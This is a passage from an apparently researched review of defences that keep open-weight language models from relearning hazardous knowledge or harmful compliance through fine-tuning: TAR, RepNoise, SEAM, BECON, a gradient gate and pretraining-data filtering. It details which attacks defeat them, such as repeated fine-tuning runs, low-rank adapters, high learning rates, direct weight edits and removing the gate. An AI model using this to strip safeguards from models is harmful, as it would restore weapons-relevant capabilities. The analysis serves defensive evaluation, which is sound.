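General knowledge scores fell by 10.6 points on average. After correcting for guessing, the original model knew about 56% of the general answers in the biology row and the TAR model knew about 40%, a loss of roughly three-tenths. In exchange, the average attacker ended up with about 14% of the hazardous biology answers instead of 61%.

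For chemistry and cybersecurity, the attacker recovered almost no hazardous knowledge, but the original model could answer only about 30% of those questions without guessing. The chemistry model therefore lost nearly as much usefulness as the biology model, though there was only about half as much knowledge to protect.

Ordinary unlearning preserves more general knowledge but is less resistant to relearning. In the first release, RMU, the method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, left general knowledge at 65.8% in the biology test, but the attacks restored the hazard score to 57.7%. The TAR model in that release scored 54.9% on general knowledge, about 11 points lower than RMU, and its hazard score after the attacks was 31.3%, about 26 points lower.

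Developers can partly choose how much usefulness to give up. With the weight λ_TR set to 1, the biology model scored 62.5% on general knowledge, and its average score after attack was 39.9%. Raising the weight to 4 lowered the general knowledge score by another 7.8 points and the attacked score by only 4.7 points. (Tamirisa and colleagues describe this gain in resistance as nearly 10%, which doesn't match their figures.) The lower weight therefore provided most of the measured resistance with less than half the loss of general knowledge, and a developer who cared about usefulness might reasonably have chosen it.

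Averaging over attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attack can damage a model so badly that it answers fewer hazardous questions than before. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried the adversarial training without Random Mapping, the model scored 47.3% on hazardous biology before attack and 35.5% after. A sensible attacker would use the model as released and get 47.3%, but an average over attacks still includes the failed ones.

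### What the retained subjects leave out

Tamirisa and colleagues measured each model's general knowledge on MMLU after excluding the subjects related to its hazard, such as the biology-related subjects for the biology model, because they expected the defence to affect those subjects. Their main table therefore has no measure of neighbouring knowledge, where the damage should be greatest.

Their training data makes such damage likely. To build the main biology dataset, they took biology passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and had a language model sort them by whether they concerned cellular biology. They used the 7,558 passages that did as text to forget and the other 42,426 as text to retain. For cybersecurity, the text to forget was about 18,000 write-ups from capture-the-flag contests, in which people practise security skills on deliberately vulnerable systems. They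 therefore tried to preserve knowledge of other biology, but treated cellular biology, a standard university subject, and capture-the-flag contests, a common training exercise for defenders, as hazards.

Using such stand-ins is reasonable because nobody should publish a dataset of real weapons text. But they make the blocked subject wider than the hazard, and TAR can distinguish the two only through the examples it receives.

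### Harmless fine-tuning of a protected model

Unlike Deng and colleagues, Tamirisa and colleagues checked whether their protected models could still learn something harmless. They fine-tuned the biology and chemistry models on economics texts and tested them on MMLU's two high-school economics subjects.

| Model | Economics, before and after fine-tuning | Hazard score, before and after fine-tuning |
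|---|---|---|
| TAR, biology | 59.7 → 64.7 | 28.1 → 30.1 |
| TAR, chemistry | 58.6 → 62.8 | 28.4 → 27.5 |

Both models improved without recovering much hazardous knowledge, so they could still learn harmless material. The test can't show how much trainability they lost, however, because there is no result for the original model fine-tuned on the same texts. The conditions were also favorable to the developer, since the learning rate was at most a tenth of those in the simulated biology attacks and economics is a subject far from biology.

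Training on text closer to the hazardous subject is riskier. When TAR blocks an attack, the attacked model's general knowledge collapses too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because preserving the model is then the attacker's problem. But they acknowledge that people with harmless purposes would have to keep hazardous text out of their training data or risk a poor model. A hospital or a biology department could hardly do that if ordinary cell biology counts as hazardous text.

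### The version that protects refusals

For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues replaced entropy with a loss that rewards the model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. The simulated attacker trained the model on harmful answers for 64 steps, and the outer loop then checked whether the model still preferred to refuse. By the end of training, the model almost always did.

The resistance carried over poorly to new attacks. After fine-tuning on a different set of 541 harmful conversations, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of the test's harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama model after the same training. Before any tampering, the TAR model was less safe than the original, complying with 31.4% of the requests compared with 14.7%.

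It also became worse at conversation, with its score falling from 8.1 to 6.3 on MT-Bench, where another language model grades a conversation over several turns. Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that the model largely keeps its harmless abilities, since some fairly capable open-weight models score lower, but they leave a full assessment to later work.

The paper's text and table disagree on several of these figures. The text gives a drop of 1.7 on MT-Bench, where the table implies 1.8, and a compliance rate after attack of 61.7%, where the table has 63.9%. The text also puts the original model and two other defences above 77%, but the table lists the original model at 72.5%. By the table's figures, TAR's compliance rate is less than nine points below the original model's, too small a difference to justify its losses.

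### How far the resistance depended on the test

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested the published TAR biology models and RepNoise, a defence by Rosati and colleagues that pushes a model's representations of harmful questions towards random noise. All the attacks used fine-tuning, the only kind of attack that either defence was claimed to withstand.

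Qi and colleagues first repeated three of the attacks originally used to test TAR, running each five times and changing only the random order of the training data. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the hazard score to about 45%. In the repeats, the scores varied widely, and the most successful run of each attack exceeded 60%, not far below the unprotected model's score. Results for RepNoise were similar. At two of the three learning rates tested, the most successful of five runs left the model about as harmful as one with no defence.

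An attacker can fine-tune a model repeatedly and keep only the best result. Each attempt is cheap, so a defence that stops four attempts in five only multiplies a small cost by about five.

The attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues used a standard training library instead of TAR's own code, and small changes in settings made some failed attacks succeed consistently. Part of TAR's protection seems to have come from instability at the start of fine-tuning, when very large gradients disrupted the model's training. In runs without that instability, most of the hazardous knowledge returned. This resembles the fault that Tamirisa and colleagues had found with negated cross-entropy, which hindered the attacker early in fine-tuning but did little afterwards.

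Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that TAR did not withstand training with low-rank adapters, the low-compute form of fine-tuning that individuals are most likely to use. However, only 2 of their 28 original attacks used adapters, so these had little effect on the average. If 2 of the 26 attacks in the final biology test had restored the full 70.5% and the other 24 had left the model at about 32%, the average would still be 35.2%. Qi and colleagues argue that a security claim should rest on the worst case.

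They also question whether either method removes knowledge at all. RepNoise models largely regained their willingness to answer harmful questions after training on just 100 harmless examples, which is hard to explain unless the ability was still there. The TAR model regained much of its hazard score after training on the text that TAR was supposed to retain. This is somewhat weaker evidence, because that text was also related to biology and might have taught the model something relevant. *Deep Ignorance* removes the documents before pretraining, which is meant to leave no such ability for fine-tuning to uncover.

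### Damage to ordinary output

Tamirisa and colleagues measured the usefulness of their knowledge-restricted models mainly with MMLU. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on the first biology model and on a corrected one that the TAR team released in October 2024. All rows but the last are percentages. In the last two rows, a higher number is worse.

| Test | Original model | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
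|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

The corrected model lost about a sixth of its MMLU score and more than nine-tenths of its GSM8K score. Qi and colleagues found that many of its answers were nonsense. MMLU scores can fail to reflect this because each answer is only one letter. On these results, the TAR model was close to useless as a chat assistant, although its MMLU score suggested a moderate decline.

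The last row used 100 basic biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?". Perplexity measures how poorly another model, here OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, predicts a text, so garbled writing scores high. A value of 16.4 means that GPT-2 predicted each token about as well, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely ones. The original model's answers scored about 4. Perplexity is a crude measure of quality, but the replies that Qi and colleagues reproduce are garbled, so the high score here almost certainly reflects garbled text.

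The corrected model was better than the first at reasoning and programming but much worse at harmless biology. The first model had kept more hazardous knowledge than its test score suggested. It scored about 25% on WMDP in the standard format, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues presented the questions as a chat and read the answers from its free-text replies. The correction fixed that weakness but also removed neighbouring knowledge, so the model no longer answered simple biology questions properly.

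### The correction and the smaller claim

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the leak to their training data. The instruction dataset meant to preserve harmless abilities contained a significant amount of the material they wanted the model to forget, so the training had been reinforcing some of the knowledge it was meant to suppress. They removed that material and trained new models by the same method. The contamination probably also explains why the first model had performed better on harmless biology.

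They confirmed that the result depended on the order of the data and found an error behind their original figures. A standard software component had been overriding their random seeds, so their tests used only data orders already used in training. After they fixed the error, the plateau in the attacker's loss held consistently for 500 steps and varied from run to run after that.

The final evaluation uses attacks of 500 steps, with results averaged over three random seeds. The first release of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* stated in its abstract that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", but the 2025 conference version also changed that claim to hundreds of steps.

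These changes address much but not all of the criticism. The new tests stop at 500 steps, which is about where the consistent protection ends and is half the minimum the first release had set for a reasonable attack. The average biology score after attack rose from 31.3% to 35.2%, even though the attacks were shorter. Averaging over three seeds shows how the defence usually performs, but it still hides the most successful attack, which is the one an attacker would keep.

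A defence can be useful even if it claims only limited protection. Qi and colleagues compare such claims to the rating of safes, where a TL-15 certificate tells buyers that a safe withstands an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. Described in the same way, TAR protects against a few hundred steps of full fine-tuning with particular settings, and offers little protection against fine-tuning with adapters. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may raise some attackers' costs, and suggest that protection against accidental loss of safeguards would be useful in itself. Tamirisa and colleagues say that attackers can eventually get around tamper-resistance, and describe it as a supplement to other measures.

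Later studies have compared TAR with newer defences. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resisting harmful fine-tuning is not enough, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. The first TAR model had already shown this weakness, as changing the question format nearly doubled its hazard score without any further training.

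## Defences designed to leave harmless fine-tuning possible

TAR's objective keeps the model good at harmless text but does not reward it for remaining able to learn from such text. Several newer defences target that ability directly. Their developers mostly worked on refusals, using a general collection of harmful questions and answers as a proxy for the hazard, so their results are only indirect evidence about hazard domains such as biology.

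### Making harmful training ruin the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, revived Henderson and colleagues' idea of a model that spoils itself under harmful training. Their method, SEAM, works on two gradients measured at the same weights. One, g_a, comes from the loss on harmful questions with harmful answers. The other, g_b, comes from the loss on ordinary instructions. SEAM adds the cosine of the angle between them to the training loss:

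L_sd(θ) = g_a·g_b / (‖g_a‖‖g_b‖).

The cosine similarity between the two gradients, g_a and g_b, is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so lowering it pushes them towards opposite directions. An attacker's step of size η down the harmful gradient changes the loss on ordinary instructions by about −η g_a·g_b. If the cosine is negative, this loss rises, and the model gets worse at following ordinary instructions as it gets better at giving harmful answers.

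A few steps of harmful fine-tuning might do little damage, so a second term raises the model's loss on harmful data in advance. The attacker then needs more steps, and the model deteriorates during them. A third term trains the model to refuse the same harmful questions. Computing the exact gradient of the cosine requires second derivatives, which SEAM avoids by measuring each gradient again at slightly shifted weights and taking the difference. Training took 500 steps and used 4,000 harmful pairs from BeaverTails, a public dataset covering 14 categories of harm, and 4,000 general instructions from Alpaca, another public dataset.

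Wang and colleagues tested SEAM mainly on Llama-2-7B, using attacks of 250 steps on 1,000 new harmful examples. They measured harmfulness as a classifier's average confidence that the model's replies were harmful. At a moderate learning rate, the unprotected model's score rose from 5% to about 78%. The protected model's score stayed near 3%, but its average on four general tests fell from 50.8% to 42.7%. At twice that learning rate, its average fell to 25.8% and its replies became strings of disconnected words.

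The results were weaker on newer models. Before any attack, protection lowered Llama 3.1 8B's general score from 61.5% to 55.2%, while Llama-2-7B lost less than a point. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if it leaves harmfulness above 10% and the general score above 30%. By that standard, one of their attacks on the protected Llama 3.1 8B succeeded, with harmfulness at 12.6% and a general score of 35.5%, although the same attack raised the unprotected model's harmfulness to 78%. SEAM also defends only against fine-tuning. An attack that edits the weights directly, without training, worked on 98% of harmful requests, about as often as on the original model.

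### Flat ground around the released weights

Nguyen and colleagues start from the condition-number theory and argue that uneven curvature can't slow an attacker who begins on a steep slope. A small example shows why. Take the loss

L(x, y) = ½(x² + 0.01y²),

whose condition number is 100 everywhere, and let the attacker use gradient descent with a step size of 1. From the point (1, 0) the loss is 0.5 and the gradient has length 1, and a single step reaches the minimum. From (0, 10) the loss is again 0.5, but the gradient has length 0.1, and cutting the loss a hundredfold takes about 230 steps. The curvature and the starting loss are the same in both cases. Only the steepness of the ground under the starting point differs.

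Their theorem puts this into a lower bound on the attacker's remaining loss. Write G_t for the gap between the loss after t steps and the lowest possible loss. For small learning rates η,

G_{t+1} ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^{t+1} G_0 − c Σ (1 − 1/κ)^{t−i} ‖∇L(θ_i)‖²,

where the sum runs over the steps taken and c is slightly less than η/2. A large κ keeps the first part close to the starting gap. The second part subtracts the squared gradients met along the way, so if those are large the bound guarantees nothing, however large κ is.

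The defence built on this argument, BECON, therefore adds a plateau term. It takes one trial step of fixed length ρ down the harmful gradient and penalises the model by the amount the harmful loss falls, which for small ρ is about ρ times the length of the gradient. Examples whose loss changes most in the trial step are weighted most heavily. Two further terms push the condition number up. The condition number is impractical to calculate exactly for a language model, so BECON splits each harmful batch into small groups, lowers the smallest squared gradient among the groups and raises the largest. Raising the largest partly counteracts the plateau term, but the term that does this has only a fiftieth of the plateau term's weight.

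An experiment on Llama-2-7B supports the view that flatness contributes more to the protection. Nguyen and colleagues prepared versions of the model in different ways, then fine-tuned each on school mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. After fine-tuning, the version with standard safety training gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. Adding only the condition-number terms to the safety training reduced this to 20.1%, adding only the plateau term reduced it to 10.4%, and adding both reduced it to 3.7%.

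The bound involves gradients along the attacker's whole path, but BECON flattens the loss only near the released weights. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which language models do not have. As expected, the protection fades once fine-tuning moves the weights out of the flattened region. With purely harmful data, the share of harmful answers was 1.0% after five epochs, 3.4% after ten, 27.5% after twenty and 50.2% after fifty. TAR reached 55.1% after fifty epochs in the same test. Nguyen and colleagues accept that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

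### How well the protected models learn

Both groups fine-tuned their protected models on harmless tasks and, unlike Tamirisa and colleagues, gave the unprotected model the same training for comparison. In SST2, the model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and in AGNEWS it sorts news articles into four topics. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval tests responses to general instructions. The last three rows use groups of MMLU subjects, with some questions used for training and others for testing. All figures are percentages for models after harmless fine-tuning, and the SEAM and BECON columns come from separate experiments.

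| Harmless task | Original | SEAM | Original | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| AGNEWS | 90.0 | 89.7 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| GSM8K | 18.8 | 17.3 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 40.4 | 43.7 | – | – |
| MMLU, mathematics and logic | 44.7 | 43.3 | – | – |
| MMLU, medicine and psychology | 51.2 | 51.8 | – | – |
| MMLU, law and politics | 52.8 | 53.5 | – | – |

This is better evidence that protected models can still be trained than any earlier defence in this field had. Neither protected model is locked, since a locked model could not have reached these scores on GSM8K or AGNEWS. Before fine-tuning, BECON had lowered Llama-2-7B's score by half a point on MMLU and by about four points on each of two common-sense and science tests, and had raised its score on a truthfulness test by nearly four points.

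However, the table is less informative than it looks. SST2, which involves sorting film reviews, takes hardly any new knowledge, and nearly every model that Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned on it, with any defence or none, scored between 92% and 95%. A task that all models learn equally well can't show a modest loss of trainability. On GSM8K, which is harder, scores fell by about 8% of the original score with SEAM and 12% with BECON. Neither drop is large enough to be sure of by itself, but the two are consistent with each other, and SEAM also did worse on MMLU's mathematics subjects.

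Neither group reports how quickly the models learned, which is also part of Rosati and colleagues' trainability condition. The results for the MMLU subjects lack a score from just before the fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B already scored 45.8% on MMLU as a whole, so an unknown part of each result predates the fine-tuning.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of task. Nguyen and colleagues also fine-tuned several safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B on 1,000 GSM8K problems with no harmful data mixed in. The table below includes the earlier defences Vaccine and Booster. Vaccine trains the model to tolerate disturbances to its internal representations. Booster penalises the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step, much as BECON's plateau term does.

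| Llama-2-7B prepared with | GSM8K after harmless training | Harmful answers after training on 20% harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 18.2 | – |
| Standard safety training | 12.2 | 23.9 |
| Vaccine | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| Booster | 16.5 | 9.1 |
| BECON | 16.0 | 3.7 |

BECON leaves a model nearly four points more trainable than standard safety training does, but about two points less trainable than it was before any safety training. (The first figure in the table comes from a separate comparison, but BECON's score is identical in both, so the set-up was probably the same.) Ordinary safety training seems to have reduced what this model could learn from the mathematics problems by a third. BECON therefore lowers trainability only for a developer who would otherwise have skipped safety training. Booster kept slightly more trainability than BECON but was less resistant.

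### When harmless data resembles the harmful set

Film reviews, news topics and school arithmetic are all very different from the harmful questions these defences train against, so the results so far cover only the easy cases. Topic-specific resistance is most likely to hurt people whose legitimate data resembles the harmful material.

SEAM's cosine term gives a rough idea of when such a user would get into trouble. What matters is the direction of the user's gradient, and the user's general performance suffers if that gradient has a negative product with g_b. Suppose that g_a and g_b have equal length and a cosine of −0.5, and that the user's gradient is a blend with a share s of g_b and 1 − s of g_a. Its product with g_b is then proportional to

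s − 0.5(1 − s) = 1.5s − 0.5,

which is positive when s is above one third. A dataset that mostly resembles ordinary instructions should therefore be safe to train on, and one that mostly resembles the harmful set should damage the model even if every line in it is innocent.

The first half of that prediction was correct. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the protected Llama-2-7B on general instructions with 20% harmful examples mixed in. Its average on general tests was 50.8%, practically the same as before, and its harmfulness score was 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the original model. A user whose data accidentally included some harmful content would probably notice no difference.

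In one experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on GPT-5-mini's answers to 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound sensitive. The protected model learned from this material without collapsing. Its general score rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, and its wrongful refusals on a separate set of safe prompts fell from 16% to 8%. It still refused 98% of unsafe prompts.

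That is encouraging, but the experiment used low-rank adapters, which barely trigger SEAM's damage even when the data is harmful. In the adapter attacks, the general score was still between 43.6% and 48.6% after training on harmful examples. Harmless data would be expected to do less damage than that, whatever direction the gradients took. Full fine-tuning on the same prompts would have been a harder test. The answers were also the kind a general assistant gives, and a model can learn to stop refusing such requests without learning specialised knowledge.

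Other results suggest that the damage may extend well beyond the data used to build the defence. Wang and colleagues trained one version of SEAM on seven of BeaverTails' categories and attacked it with the other seven, and at high learning rates the model still collapsed. Developers want this kind of generalization, and Rosati and colleagues ask for it, but it leaves legitimate users unsure how far the blocked region extends beyond the examples that define it. Users who trigger the collapse can't repair the model afterwards, either. Fifty epochs of training on 10,000 harmless, harmful or mixed examples restored almost none of what it had lost. They would have to download the original again and guess which part of their data had caused the collapse.

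SEAM's trainability tests use no MMLU subjects closely related to the usual hazard domains. The medical group includes clinical knowledge and anatomy but not virology or college biology, and no group includes computer security.

BECON's harmless tasks are all distant too, but Nguyen and colleagues ran one experiment on a hazard domain. They used an existing unlearning method to suppress Zephyr-7B's knowledge of WMDP's biology material, with and without BECON's terms, and then fine-tuned both versions on that material. After three epochs, the version without BECON had gone from 26% to 51% on WMDP's biology questions, while the version with it was still at 26%, close to chance. In another test with 60 training examples, the version without BECON scored 63% and the version with it scored 36%, so even with the defence, 60 examples were enough to restore some of the knowledge.

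Nguyen and colleagues report only the biology score for that experiment. The model was trained to retain general encyclopaedia text, so nothing in the objective rewarded keeping ordinary biology. They also did not fine-tune the protected model on a harmless subject, although this was their only experiment that could have shown whether a virologist can still train a model that resists relearning weapons-relevant biology.

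### Cutting off learning one example at a time

SEAM and BECON reshape the whole loss surface. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, instead put a gate inside the model that lets through gradients from some training examples and blocks those from others. They place it after the last of the Transformer layers, which do most of a language model's computation, so that a blocked example doesn't update the layers below the gate.

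To build the gate, they run harmful examples through the model and collect each token's hidden state at that point. They then find the directions in which these states have no component, which together make up the null space. If every harmful state had the form (a, b, 0), for example, the null space would be the third axis. A fixed matrix W keeps only the part of a hidden state h that lies in the null space, so hW is zero for the harmful states. In the example, a harmless state with a non-zero third coordinate would give a non-zero result.

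The model then replaces h with

O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h,

which has the same direction as h but a different length. Every term in the gradient of this expression contains hW (or hWᵀ, which is equal because W is symmetric), so the gradient vanishes when hW does. A second component divides the length out again, and the model's answers stay the same. On a general question set, accuracy with this component was 66.0% for Qwen3-14B and 60.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, exactly as without it.

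Real harmful examples don't fit a null space perfectly, so in practice the defence uses a threshold. It calculates r = ‖hW‖/‖h‖, the fraction of the hidden state that lies in the null space, and sets the gradient to zero if r is at or below the threshold. Before release, Huang and colleagues set the threshold to the largest r among their harmful examples, so that the defence blocks all of them.

The defence depends on users leaving the gate in place. Huang and colleagues call their setting "partially protected open-weight" release and exclude any attack that deletes, bypasses, replaces or retrains the gate. For an ordinary open-weight model, that exclusion leaves out much of the problem. They suggest fusing the gate with neighbouring layers to make it harder to remove, but describe their own attempt at this as a preliminary feasibility check.

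The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model answered and, in the last column, the percentage of harmless examples the gate let through.

| Model and source of harmful data | Answered before attack | After attack, no gate | After attack, with gate | Harmless examples let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, JailbreakBench | 4 | 55 | 4 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B, HarmBench | 5 | 29 | 5 | 100 |
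| Qwen3-14B, BeaverTails | 7 | 21.5 | 7 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 1 | 74 | 1 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 4 | 37 | 4 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 3.5 | 78 | 3.5 | 69 |

The gate's resistance looks perfect because it was tested on data used to build or calibrate it. For JailbreakBench and HarmBench, the attacker trained on the same 100 examples used to build the gate. For BeaverTails, the examples used to set the gate's threshold included the attacker's data. If the gate blocks every example in a dataset, training on that dataset leaves the layers below the gate essentially unchanged, so the scores before and after must match. The experiment shows that the gate's rule works as written, but it provides little evidence of how well the gate would resist an attacker who uses other data.

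The last column counts the harmless examples that could still teach the model something. It isn't a trainability score in the sense used for SEAM and BECON, and Huang and colleagues report no accuracy on any harmless task after fine-tuning. When BeaverTails was the source of harmful examples, the gate stopped 21% of harmless examples in one model and 31% in the other. BeaverTails also contains harmless answers, which Huang and colleagues note are harder to separate from the harmful ones than Alpaca's general instructions are. A user could make up for a random loss of three examples in ten by collecting more, but the gate stops the examples that most resemble the harmful set. For someone working close to a hazard, those may be the examples they wanted the model to learn from.

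Further training can also move the hidden states while the gate stays fixed. Huang and colleagues trained the Qwen model on data unlike the examples used to set the gate's threshold, and compared three learning rates. The gate blocked all the harmful examples at the two lower rates, but the share of harmless examples it let through fell from 78% at the lowest rate to 59% at the middle one. At the highest rate it let through all the harmful and harmless examples. The appendix describes the training data as harmless, but the main text describes the same test as one where some harmful examples escape the gate. If the appendix is right, an ordinary user who trains at a high enough learning rate could disable the protection without knowing it was there.

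A gate of this kind would have trouble covering a whole hazard domain, because each harmful example uses up more directions. No exact null space remained after 13 to 91 examples, depending on the model and dataset. Huang and colleagues can use more examples by accepting directions that the harmful examples use only slightly. With the threshold set to block 95% of the harmful examples, a Qwen gate built from about 200 BeaverTails examples let through every harmless example, but one built from 500 let through little more than 60%. By comparison, Tamirisa and colleagues used thousands of passages to mark out biology for TAR.

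## Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

The language-model defences described so far all start with a model that has already learned the hazardous material and try to keep an attacker from recovering it. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed the material before training began. They work at the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their method, pretraining-data filtering, changes only the text the model learns from. They trained the same model with and without the filters, so they could attribute differences in the results to the missing documents, apart from chance variation between training runs.

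Each model has 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion made up an annealing stage, in which developers finish the training on better and more specialised text. Half of the annealing text was more web pages, and most of the rest was scientific papers, questions with answers, and Wikipedia. The researchers used more scientific text here than usual so that the unfiltered model would learn some hazardous biology that filtering could prevent.

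### A list of words and a second reader

The filters start from 24,453 papers that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP as a stand-in for weapons-relevant biology. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, list the technical terms in about 15,000 of these papers. They then had it check whether each term was relevant to biological risk, and dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The resulting blocklist has 6,178 terms, and the filter flags any document containing at least two of them. Looking up words takes no specialised hardware, and this step alone cleared more than 91% of the web pages.

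The blocklist is broad. A published sample of 100 terms includes families of dangerous viruses, but also "bioinformatics", "memory B cells", "inactivated vaccine" and Taq polymerase, an enzyme laboratories commonly use to copy DNA. On a labelled test set, mostly biology papers and rewritten versions of them, the blocklist found 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. These figures imply that it also flagged about half of the harmless documents.

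A classifier can then review what the blocklist flags. The researchers trained ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier scores each flagged document in chunks, and the filter removes the document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they set the threshold at 0.0105, which meant the filter could remove a document even if the classifier gave it only about a 1% chance of being hazardous.

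The table shows how the main filters combine the two steps, and what percentage of documents each one removed.

| Filter | Pretraining | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Blocklist only, 8.42% | Blocklist only, 9.36% |
| Weak | Blocklist only, 8.42% | Blocklist and classifier, 4.96% |
| Extra weak | Blocklist and classifier with a threshold of 0.5, 0.94% | The same, 2.02% |

The weak and strong filters are equally strict for ten-elevenths of the training, so their names are a little misleading. In both, the blocklist removed about 35 million web pages, more than a thousand times the number of papers the researchers had started from. To keep the training the same length, they trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text a second time. For the weak filter, they also replaced the documents removed from the annealing stage with ones the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount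 of science about the same.

The weak filter added 0.61% to the computation, and using both steps throughout added 0.83%. About half of the larger figure came from generating extra examples with a large language model, mainly to train the classifier. That part doesn't grow with the size of the model being trained, so the percentage could be lower for a larger one. These figures leave out the expert work behind the labelled papers. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on WMDP's datasets and questions, and a developer who wanted to filter another hazard domain would first need something equivalent.

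### Circuit breaking as a comparison

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a defence that developers apply to a finished model. It trains low-rank adapters to keep the model's internal activations unchanged on harmless text and to turn them at right angles to the original activations on hazardous text, so that the later layers no longer receive the information they need to answer. A stronger version adds latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations in ways that draw out hazardous answers and trains the model not to give them.

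Earlier comparisons had found circuit breaking to be the most tamper-resistant defence of its kind. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR because they considered it expensive and delicate, so their experiments don't directly compare TAR with filtering.

They also changed how they measured hazardous knowledge, because test-taking shortcuts work on many of WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. A score on the full test can therefore overstate what a model knows. The researchers removed those 405 questions to make a more robust multiple-choice test. They also made a completion test of 1,076 questions, in which they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the others, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.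 Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

### General tests before any attack

Exact scores appear in EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the documentation published with the models. PIQA tests physical common sense, LAMBADA tests predicting the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter | Circuit breaking | Circuit breaking with latent training |
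|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 | 29.5 | 27.4 |
| WMDP biology, completion | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 | 29.1 | 24.4 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 | 43.6 | 42.7 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 76.2 |
| LAMBADA | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 | 45.8 | 51.9 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 50.5 | 54.9 |

Both filtered models scored near chance on the completion test but clearly above chance on the multiple-choice test. After correcting for guessing, the unfiltered model scored about 24% there and the weakly filtered one about 12%. The filtered models' remaining score could come from hazardous text that got past the filter, sensible inference from ordinary biology, or shortcuts in the test that the researchers hadn't removed. Before any tampering, circuit breaking suppresses correct multiple-choice answers better than filtering does.

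Filtering barely changed the general scores. The weak filter lowered MMLU by 0.1 points and the strong filter by 1.7, whereas TAR had lowered general knowledge by more than 10 points on average. The weak filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA is probably not a real benefit, because scores on that test are sensitive to details of the training. The unfiltered model's score fell from 63.0% to 47.1% during annealing alone. The average score on the other three tests was 59.0% without filtering, 59.2% with the weak filter and 58.3% with the strong one.

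The extra-weak filter removed about a ninth as many web pages as the other filters, but its average reduction in scores on the two hazard tests was more than three-fifths of theirs. Its MMLU score was 44.1%, slightly below the weak filter's, even though it removed far less text, so differences of less than a point between single training runs are probably noise.

### Whether ordinary biology suffered

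O'Brien and colleagues also split MMLU into subjects unrelated to biology and a group made up of high-school and college biology. They chart these results without printing the scores, and describe the effect of filtering on the general tests as minor. They claim no apparent net degradation only for abilities outside biology. Their reading suggests that textbook biology suffered little, but this claim is weaker than the one for other subjects. The overall MMLU score can't show whether they are right, because a loss confined to two subjects would barely change it.

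Neither group includes virology or medical genetics, which the researchers left out because they overlap too much with WMDP's questions. That is a sensible way to separate hazard from non-hazard, but it means the study has no separate score for the subjects where the losses should be largest.

The removed documents give reason to expect some loss of medical knowledge. The weak filter removed from the annealing data a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from patients with hepatitis B, and a report on immune cells in transplanted lungs. It also removed an article on oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic and an encyclopaedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Losing the medical research is more serious for anyone who wants a medical model, and the samples suggest that the filter often removed such papers.

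The researchers did not measure their filters' accuracy on the training data, but they think the false-positive rate was probably high. They regard better classification as a solvable engineering problem, and the next section covers finer filters. In its summary of *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI concludes more optimistically that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much, since the models performed so well without nearly a tenth of their documents. This conclusion holds for the abilities the study measured.

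### Ten thousand steps of biology papers

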